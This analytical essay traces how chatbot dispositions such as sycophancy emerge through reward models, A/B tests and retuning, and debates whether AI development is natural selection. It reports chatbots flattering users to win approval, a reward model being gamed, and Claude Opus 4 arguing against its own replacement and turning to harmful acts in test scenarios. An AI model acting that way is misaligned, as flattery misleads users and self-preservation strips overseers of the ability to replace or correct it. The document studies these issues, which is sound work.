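A metric can also measure a real preference for something that is bad for the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use the model again, which a company that judged its chatbot by return rates would count as a success. Researchers from OpenAI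 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may chat more, but it is another reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit.

The gap tends to widen as developers optimise harder. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, represents the pressure of optimisation by a number N, with larger values pushing further towards the highest-scoring answers. The simplest illustration is to take the best of N answers. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user and that the reward model always prefers those. The chance that the chosen answer flatters is:

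1 − 0.9ᴺ

This is 34 per cent for N = 4 and 81 per cent for N = 16. Real reward models are less consistent, but even a weak preference for flattery can have a large effect if training applies it often enough.

Meta had a different failure with the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. They compared each new version with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test, in which each typically received 10 per cent of traffic. They measured breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much those people used them. Of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

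Version 12 was the exception. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its answers above those of version 11 in 70.7 per cent of cases, an unusually large apparent improvement. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7 per cent. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Training had produced answers that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent, and treat anything above 65 per cent, or a large gap between the rates for the two sets of conversations, as a warning.

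An A/B test could reveal the problem with version 12 because it did badly on Meta's own metric. HH did well on OpenAI's metrics, so its A/B test only made the company more confident. More accurate predictions of user behaviour would have helped with version 12 but not with HH, because people's immediate reactions to HH were a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted.

Developers can make this harder to notice by using the same measure for training and for approving releases. Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. They suggested using the model to block releases that users would like less. However, nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on the reward model, so the correlation might be weaker for a version that had learned to say "bye". They also recommended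 combining the score with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Developers can end up with a flattering chatbot even if they don't use hearts or thumbs as feedback. Many now have another AI model score answers against written criteria, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that this can also increase sycophancy if the criteria treat validating users and correcting them less as supportive or courteous. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators because ordinary users' reactions were too noisy. They used only two predictions of user behaviour, whether someone would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and only to pick training examples. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several recognisable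 behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers could then see which behaviour was inflating the score and penalise it.

### Complaints, owners and written aims

Developers also retune chatbots for reasons largely unrelated to a reward model, such as user complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-August OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints that it was too formal, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

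Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been so intense. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT could be a friend again because the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Users could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

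Complaints and usage goals both favoured a warmer chatbot, so the episode can't show which mattered more. Complaints are also biased, since they come from people who care enough to write. In April the most vocal users objected to flattery, and four months later vocal users, who may well have been different people, objected to its absence. Offering several personalities means developers don't have to satisfy both groups with one setting, and it lets users make some of the choices that developers had made for them.

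A company's owner can order a change that no metric supports. People often suspect that this happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other cases. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Varunprajan's blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* compares that behaviour, and Grok's extravagant praise of Musk, to settings on a dial, but it doesn't establish that Musk asked for either. The May incident does show that someone with access to the prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without any sign that users want it.

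Developers can also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public document used in at least two steps of the loop. The company considers agreement with the Spec, among other things, when it chooses reward signals, and the expert testers use the Spec's values to judge whether a candidate feels right.

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In it, OpenAI explicitly rejects the kind of target that went wrong in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage stating that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails the people it serves where they most need its help. OpenAI asks the model to consider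 how users might respond if they had relevant information or more time to think. It also warns against the opposite mistake of deciding privately what somebody "really" wants and acting on that.

The revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants the model to adapt its style to each user, based on their comments and context. Objectivity remains a firmer default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still give a neutral account.

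User feedback may therefore influence a model's tone more than its treatment of facts. The two are hard to separate in practice. For example, praise for a bad business plan is both friendly in tone and wrong about the plan. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Written aims also need tests to enforce them. The Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec either, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn its values.

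### Gaps in the public record

Developers tend to explain an update at length only after it has gone wrong in public. OpenAI had not planned to announce the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. If users had not complained, outsiders might never have learned about the new reward signal or the testers' doubts. Meta's papers partly correct for this, since *CharacterFlywheel* reports mostly successes, but a company also has reasons to publicise its successes. Neither kind of account shows how often a metric misleads developers in routine updates.

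Outsiders also can't check most of what OpenAI has said about its best-known failure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, pointed out three months later that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Nor had it disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide whether to release a model. The cause is also uncertain. The brief quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so some of the flattery may have come from those instructions rather than from the thumbs-up reward.

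To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to test HH with and without that message, and compare it with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. It would also have to report how much the rejected candidates flattered users, since the share of the change that came from choosing HH depends on how HH compares with them.

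## Which chatbot lineages survive and get copied

Some chatbots have gained users much faster than others, and some models have many more descendants. A model's disposition could explain these differences, but so could its price, its capability, how its company distributes it, or how long people have been using it.

### How far user shares move

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT's share of the global market for AI assistants fell from 65.3 per cent in December 2024 to 46.4 per cent in May 2026 (Business Standard, *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*). The table covers the last five months of that period. Gemini's share for December is derived from user numbers.

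| | Monthly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Growth | Share, December | Share, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 6% | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | 24% | about 27% | 27.7% |
| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | 307% | 3% | 10.3% |

ChatGPT lost share even though it gained 60 million users, because the whole market grew by about 20 per cent.

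These movements are large, but they may have had little effect on average behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude flattered users 20 percentage points less often than every other chatbot. Its 7.3-point gain in market share would have lowered the average rate of flattery by about 1.5 points. OpenAI could have lowered the average by more than 9 points with one release that made ChatGPT flatter users 20 points less often.

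Sensor Tower's explanations for the growth have little to do with disposition. In Business Standard's *AI Assistant Market*, the firm's Seema Shah says that Google's integration of Gemini into Android phones has probably contributed meaningfully to Gemini's growth. About 81 per cent of Gemini's users are on Android, compared with 70 per cent of ChatGPT's. But Gemini's monthly users on Apple's iOS also rose by more than 800 per cent in a year, so Android integration can't be the whole explanation. Shah attributes Claude's growth to demand from professionals, researchers and software developers.

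Disposition may still have played a part. A programmer might prefer a chatbot that admits its mistakes, for example. But the eight chatbots in Sensor Tower's ranking are too few for a regression to separate the effect of disposition from the effects of price, capability and distribution. Also, neither Sensor Tower nor the other firms that estimate market shares report any measure of disposition.

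The shares also depend heavily on what is counted. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reports figures from the firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent between January 2025 and January 2026, while Grok's rose from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. But Grok had only 3.3 per cent of the global market measured by Sensor Tower that May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a far larger lead for ChatGPT, but it counts web and app sessions across only six services. People can also start using a second chatbot without leaving the first. Kantrowitz reports that 20 per cent of chatbot users had at least two apps by the end of 2025, up from 5 per cent two years earlier.

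All these figures are for products rather than models. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model several times during this period, and most users moved to the new one without choosing to.

### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

The best-known case of users trying to save a particular model is GPT-4o. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), only the original model has been the default for as long. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that there was no transition period. Old GPT-4o conversations continued with GPT-5 when users reopened them.

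Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

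GPT-4o's disposition seems to have helped bring it back. OpenAI said some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, with up to two reasons counted per post. Of those 22,879 posts, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28 per cent said nothing else could replace it.

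Both samples consist of posts by people who used a protest hashtag, often repeatedly. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. The samples help explain why the protesters wanted GPT-4o, but can't show how many other users agreed.

Some of the protest was also about the way OpenAI had removed the model. About half of the posts in Lai's sample that described the change in the most coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made claims about users' rights (16 of 31), compared with 15 per cent of the posts with little or no such language. People might have protested against the sudden loss of any model they were used to. In November 2026 users also objected to the retirement of GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that they considered its replacement inferior. OpenAI had introduced the main version of GPT-5.6 only in July, so if users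 objected because they were used to it, they had got used to it quickly.

Complaints about a new model can also be about both its disposition and its capability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who had liked GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction but complained that GPT-5 made things up and pretended to have read a story that it clearly hadn't. The user was objecting both to worse criticism and to a kind of dishonesty.

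The 0.1 per cent figure is also an unreliable measure of GPT-4o's appeal. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, who had to select it, whereas it had previously been the default for 451 days. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked, which would have made GPT-4o less useful to the people most attached to it. Since ChatGPT had about a billion monthly users, 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people a day.

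GPT-4o's warmth may have appealed to users but counted against the model at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing, and suggests that some users had become attached to the model. According to Wu, OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that it didn't behave as it should, and hoped it would die soon. This doesn't establish why OpenAI retired the model, since the company's stated reasons were low usage and improvements to the newer models.

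The protest therefore only delayed GPT-4o's retirement, by about six months. It may have had a larger effect on the successors. OpenAI said the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Suppose GPT-4o flattered users 20 percentage points more often than the default model. Keeping it for 0.1 per cent of users would raise the average rate of flattery by only 0.02 points, whereas retuning the default to flatter one point more often would raise it about 50 times as much. Retuning can thus spread a trait that users like even after the model they liked has been retired.

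### How developers decide what to retire

Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with the number it serves. It says in *Model deprecations* that it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Models from the same company therefore compete for its computers, as well as with other companies' products for users. The company decides which of its models get that computing capacity, although it may consider usage.

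OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give limited usage as the reason for retiring GPT-4.5 and o3 in 2026. OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, compared with 15 for GPT-4o, which had attracted much more protest. Models often last longer in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses them. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 but kept it available to developers in the API.

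Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI made no promise about GPT-4o's weights in its announcement of the model's retirement. Like seeds in a seed bank, preserved weights let a company bring a model back unchanged, even if it no longer has users.

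Claude Opus 3 is a clearer case than GPT-4o of a model surviving because of its disposition. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude website, and to others on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the choice to traits that made the model interesting to study and popular with users, including its honesty, emotional sensitivity and playfulness. Its admirers included Anthropic staff. The company has not committed to keeping other models available in the same way. Opus 3 remained available because Anthropic valued its character enough to pay to keep it running, not because it was outcompeting newer models.

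Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models, and Anthropic provided both. In principle, a tendency to make such requests could affect how long a model lasts. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic regards this as a safety risk and says that part of the answer is to train models to view retirement more positively. It is therefore trying to remove a disposition that might otherwise help a model survive.

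### Copying on Hugging Face

Companies rarely disclose how their commercial models descend from one another, but records are better for models with downloadable weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. For many of these models, the developers had listed the model they started from, so the researchers could assemble family trees.

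Reproduction on Hugging Face is very uneven. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over several generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own, and one of those had many more than the other. This is differential reproduction, but the family tree doesn't show what caused it. Developers may copy a model because it is small enough for their computers, has a suitable licence or came out at the right time. Many of the models also aren't chatbots, including the most downloaded one, which detects explicit images.

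Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the models' metadata, such as their licences, languages and tasks. Models in the same family had more similar metadata than randomly paired models did. However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

Undirected mutation would produce the opposite pattern, because changes in either sibling can make the two differ, while only one set of changes separates a parent from its child. Suppose that a label changes in a fraction m of offspring, independently in each. The chances that two models have the same label are then:

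- parent and child: 1 − m
- two siblings, if changes lead to many different labels: about (1 − m)²
- two siblings, if every change leads to the same new label: (1 − m)² + m²

If m is 0.8, a child matches its parent 20 per cent of the time. Siblings match about 4 per cent of the time if the changes are scattered, but 68 per cent if they are all in the same direction. In this simple model, siblings are more alike than parent and child only if changes are directed and frequent, with m above one half.

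Licences provide more direct evidence of directed variation. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 cases of inheritance. Laufer and colleagues looked for an ordering of the 20 most common licences in which most changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best ordering fitted 84 per cent of the changes, whereas random changes would fit about half. It runs broadly from restrictive and commercial licences, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, to licences that allow freer use. Some of these changes may violate the terms of the parent's licence.

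In the simple model above, a change rate of 15 per cent is too low for licences to explain the similarity of siblings. Licences could still contribute if the changes are concentrated in certain families. For instance, if every child of a Gemma model switched to the same freer licence, the siblings would match one another but not the parent.

Some of the similarity may also come from how people fill in the entries. Siblings share a tag that names their parent, and the parent does not have that tag. Laufer and colleagues found similar patterns in model cards, the documents that describe each model, but about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two developers who use the same software may therefore produce similar cards for quite different models.

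Even if the direction is real, it belongs to the transmission term, because it concerns how children differ from their parents. Selection would require models with freer licences to have more descendants, and the ordering doesn't test that. Laufer and colleagues also didn't examine the models' weights or talk to any of the models. A child could stay as flattering as its parent while changing its licence, or become much blunter while keeping every label. The study is good evidence that people who modify models often change the labels in the same direction, but it can't show whether they do the same to dispositions.

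### What a successor inherits

A new version of a chatbot can inherit several things from the old one, and its disposition may depend on any of them.

| What passes on | How it passes on | Effect on disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer copies them, then usually trains them further | An exact copy behaves the same way under the same instructions, but further training can change it |
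| Training data and ratings | The developer reuses some and adds more | They tend to recreate the behaviour that earlier raters liked |
| Reward models | The developer reuses or retrains them | They pass on earlier preferences, including mistaken ones |
| Written aims | Staff revise a document | They describe the intended disposition but can't guarantee it |
| System prompt and settings | The developer copies or edits them | The same text or setting can affect a new model differently |
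| Users and conversations | The company moves them to the new model | None directly, but they give the successor an audience |

A developer can move a chatbot's users to a new model even if it doesn't resemble the old one. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. In biology, a lineage normally keeps its place in a population through the success of its offspring. OpenAI instead gives each new model users from the start, though they can leave if they dislike it.

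Successors also differ in how much they inherit. OpenAI says that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but spent longer thinking, which makes the two very closely related. GPT-5.3-Codex combined the training methods of two product lines, so in a sense it had two parents. When GPT-4o left ChatGPT, the service's voice and image features kept using a similar base model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Close relatives of GPT-4o therefore survived in products where its writing style mattered less.

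A chatbot's dispositions can change while its name stays the same. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. Less than three weeks later it updated the model to be "more measured and grounded in tone". OpenAI also changes its written aims for its models. It announced four updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the larger revision that October.

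Some changes are accidental. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on easier settings and, by mistake, shortened it on the "Extended" setting as well. This mistake was closer to a random mutation than most retuning is, but the company noticed it and reversed it on 4 February.

The best way to measure how faithfully dispositions pass from one version to the next is to give successive models the same test. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) did this for several generations of GPT models because #keep4o users had called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", and it concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, users may have been missing some other part of GPT-4o's style, such as its readiness to agree with them. Two answers might also get the same empathy score even though one feels much warmer to the reader.

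Later researchers will find it hard to settle this because GPT-4o changed while it was in service. Wu reports that the most recent fixed version in the API dates from 20 November 2024. OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT after that, and offered the updated version to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest until 17 February 2026. Anyone who tests GPT-4o through the API now is testing an earlier version than the one people were trying to save.

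## The dispute over whether directed change counts as selection

Everyone in this dispute accepts that developers change chatbots on purpose, but they disagree about whether Darwin's theory, which explains how organisms become well adapted without a designer, also covers designed changes. One common answer is to call such changes Lamarckian, Lo and Zhao's word for inherited learning, though only some of the word's meanings fit retuning.

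### What "Lamarckian" means

Lamarck believed that offspring inherit the changes their parents acquire during life. In the standard example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach high leaves, and its calves are born with longer necks. People also call changes "Lamarckian" when they tend to be useful, or when somebody intends them. *Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) points out that Lamarck himself emphasised neither will nor intention, and that the association comes from a hostile critic, Georges Cuvier. *Is cultural evolution Lamarckian?* (Kronfeldner, 2007) also discusses a transformational pattern, in which a population changes because its members change, rather than because some replace others.

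| Meaning | Example | Does retuning show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance of acquired traits | A chatbot picks up a habit in use, and its successor starts out with it | Sometimes |
| Directed variation | A developer trains new versions to be blunter | Almost always |
| Change by intention | A developer wants a blunter chatbot and gets one | Often, but many of the resulting traits are unintended |
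| Transformational pattern | Every company makes its chatbot blunter, and no users switch | Yes, within each lineage |

Directed variation can have effects that nobody intended. When Meta's developers trained a chatbot to get more hearts from users, it also began to say goodbye too often, which nobody had wanted. A developer could also set out to improve a chatbot without directing the variation, by changing its training settings at random to see what works.

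Whether retuning passes on acquired traits depends on which part of a chatbot corresponds to its genes. Biologists distinguish the genotype, an organism's inherited instructions, from the phenotype, the organism that develops from them. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that without some such distinction, nobody can tell inheritance from infection. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, Hodgson gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog. The second dog has something that the first one acquired, but no biologist would call that Lamarckian inheritance. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1982 that the spread of ideas between people is also more like infection than inheritance.

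If a chatbot's weights are its genotype and its behaviour is its phenotype, then most retuning edits the genotype directly. This is closer to genetic engineering than to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during their lives. But a developer could change the system prompt to make a model warmer, then train the next model to imitate the resulting conversations without that prompt. The warmth would begin as a change in the old model's behaviour and pass into its successor's weights, which is close to Lamarckian inheritance.

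Hodgson might still find the label "Lamarckian" misleading. People learn a language by imitating what others say, so they always copy through behaviour. Hodgson accepts that imitated behaviour can become a habit, but thinks this differs too much from Lamarck's idea, in which an organism's acquired traits alter its own hereditary material. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, wrote in 2011 that Hodgson and Knudsen considered cultural evolution strictly non-Lamarckian. Hodgson replied that they had never said so, and objected to the label only because it misleads.

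Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who also study cultural evolution, use the more precise term "guided variation" for cases where someone copies a skill, improves it through trial and error, and passes on the improved version. They contrast this with biased transmission, in which people choose which of several existing versions to copy. Of the two, only guided variation can cause change when everyone already does the same thing. In retuning, training resembles guided variation, and choosing which candidate to release resembles biased transmission. The main difference is that the developer, rather than the chatbot, does most of the trial and error.

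None of these meanings rules out selection. Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a planet where giraffes pass on their stretched necks, and ask why the calves don't also inherit their parents' rheumatism and failing eyesight. Something has to separate the useful changes from the harmful ones. Retuning a chatbot can also produce both kinds, which is one reason developers test candidates and discard some. Hodgson and Knudsen argue in a second paper, *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (2006), that neither human intention nor the inheritance of acquired traits prevents Darwin's principles from applying. Kronfeldner likewise concludes that a system can be Darwinian even with directed changes. This leaves open how much of the change in chatbots comes from selection, and who or what does the selecting.

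### Hendrycks on breeders who have little choice

Hendrycks makes the much stronger claim that nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. His standard for inheritance requires each version to resemble its immediate predecessor, but it doesn't require copying or reproduction. A lineage can therefore meet it easily, even if it becomes unrecognisable within a year.

Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which developers patch every week and redesign over the years. He describes both kinds of change as evolution. When Microsoft gave up on Internet Explorer, it moved to a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome, and Hendrycks counts this as Chrome spreading its information. On this view, a company that deliberately retrains its chatbot to resemble a popular rival also helps that rival spread.

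An obvious objection is that people choose how chatbots change, so the process is artificial selection, like dog breeding. Hendrycks answers in an appendix that the people nominally in control often have little real choice, because companies have to keep up with their competitors and so choose what competition rewards rather than what they would prefer. Hendrycks writes that selecting an AI to make it more competitive is "easily interpreted as natural selection". *Darwin's LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes natural selection as a force that shapes AI independently of anyone's intentions.

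OpenAI's drive for more daily users in October 2025 fits this description fairly well. But six months earlier the company had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that was bringing users back more often. If competition had left it no choice, it would have kept that version. One could reply that OpenAI was protecting its reputation, which also helps it compete, but then the theory becomes hard to test, because almost any company decision can be described as competitive after the fact.

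Hendrycks adds that a company that removes a selfish trait may only make its product less competitive, while another company keeps the trait and wins. Some systems may also become too embedded in other services to withdraw. He thinks anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. With chatbots, however, users may switch products quite quickly and still change the average disposition much less than one retuning of the most popular chatbot does. Hendrycks can still count that retuning as selection if competition forced the developer to do it, so much of his case depends on how constrained developers are.

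### "Without developmental bias"

Hendrycks' appendix also contains a stricter version of the conditions for natural selection, which he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. For a trait to evolve by natural selection in a population with discrete generations, it is enough that:

- individuals differ in the trait;
- the trait is correlated with how much information individuals leave behind, partly because the trait itself has an effect;
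- the differences can be retained, "and retained without developmental bias".

Under the causal requirement, some of the growth in the chatbot market does not count as selection for disposition. If Gemini gained users because it came with their phones, it was not selected for its disposition.

The phrase "without developmental bias" matters more for retuning. A natural reading is that offspring must not differ from their parents in a consistent direction, since such differences could cancel the effect of selection. Consider again the two chatbots from the beginning, which flatter 60 and 20 per cent of the time. When the first one's share of users grows from 50 to 75 per cent, average flattery rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Now suppose that both developers also make their chatbots flatter 10 points less often. The new average is:

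0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 10 = 40 per cent

Flattery still helps a chatbot gain users, and each new version still resembles its predecessor more than it resembles the rival. But the average level of flattery hasn't changed.

Retuning does not always have this effect. If the first developer had raised its chatbot's rate by 5 points and the second had lowered its own by 15, the changes would have cancelled out when weighted by the new shares, and the average would have risen to 50 per cent as before. Retuning therefore breaks the condition only if it pushes the population in some direction overall. (Biologists also use "developmental bias" for the tendency of growing organisms to produce some variants more readily than others. Retuning is usually biased in that sense too, because developers try the changes they expect to work.)

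However, Hendrycks presents these conditions as sufficient, so failing to meet them doesn't rule out selection. If developers all push their chatbots in the same direction, the conditions no longer guarantee that the trait will evolve by natural selection, but selection may still be happening alongside the retuning. In the example above, selection was raising flattery by 10 points the whole time.

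Hendrycks' main text does call retention necessary, but only in the sense that earlier generations influence later ones in some way. Almost any retuned chatbot meets that condition. It would be a mistake to use this looser version to show that chatbots qualify and then use the stricter one to predict what will happen to them.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but think those conditions are very easy to meet. They use another of Godfrey-Smith's ideas, that evolving populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. For example, most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but don't mutate. An empire that expands at its neighbours' expense is also marginal because it grows without clearly reproducing.

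| Feature | A clear Darwinian case | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional small errors | Exact for copies of the same model, much looser for new versions |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Also price, advertising and default settings |
| Ancestry | One or two parents | Methods and data from many sources |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
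| Source of variants | Mutations without an aim | Mostly developers with an aim |
| What does the selecting | An environment without foresight | Users and developers, who have some foresight |

Like chatbots, bacteria can acquire traits from distant relatives, which they do by exchanging genes, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They consider intelligent direction the most important difference. It can affect both which variants arise and which survive, and they think its effect on survival matters more. For example, plant breeders sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and then keep the plants they like. The crop ends up suiting the breeder even though the mutations were undirected.

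Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. Dogs are domesticated because people decide which of them breed, while house cats are less so because most choose their own mates. Chatbots are closer to dogs, since people at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models.

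A domesticated chatbot isn't necessarily safe. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Domestication can also be reversed, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could become selfish and very dangerous.

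Breeders can also produce traits they never thought about. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder sets out to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best. In one of his examples, a man breeds from his best pointers because he wants good dogs. He has no thought of permanently altering the breed, but it changes if many owners do the same.

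OpenAI's choice of the flattering version of GPT-4o was both methodical and unconscious selection. The company methodically favoured versions that brought users back, and in doing so it also favoured flattery. The selection for flattery was unconscious in the sense that the company wasn't trying to select it, although a few testers had noticed the problem.

### The charge that Hendrycks changes his meaning

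Boudry and Friederich's main criticism is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In simplified form, they attribute to him this argument:

1. Anything that meets Lewontin's conditions undergoes natural selection.
2. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish individuals.
4. Therefore, AI development will tend to produce selfish AI.

Step 1 uses a minimal sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, but step 3 is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors with an aim in mind. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Dogs are therefore a counterexample to step 3 if both steps use the minimal sense. Using the blind sense in both steps avoids this problem, but then the argument's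 defenders have to show that AI development is blind.

Hendrycks' argument about constrained breeders could fill this gap. If competition dictates every choice, it matters little that a person carries it out. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can reward safety as easily as selfishness. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes, regulators investigate them, and an unsafe airline can go bankrupt. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that commercial pressure would erode its standards.

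These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. They are less reassuring about flattery, because everyone notices a plane crash, while someone who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot may be delighted with it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders didn't understand genetics either. Some breeding experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, but this did not make the selection blind.

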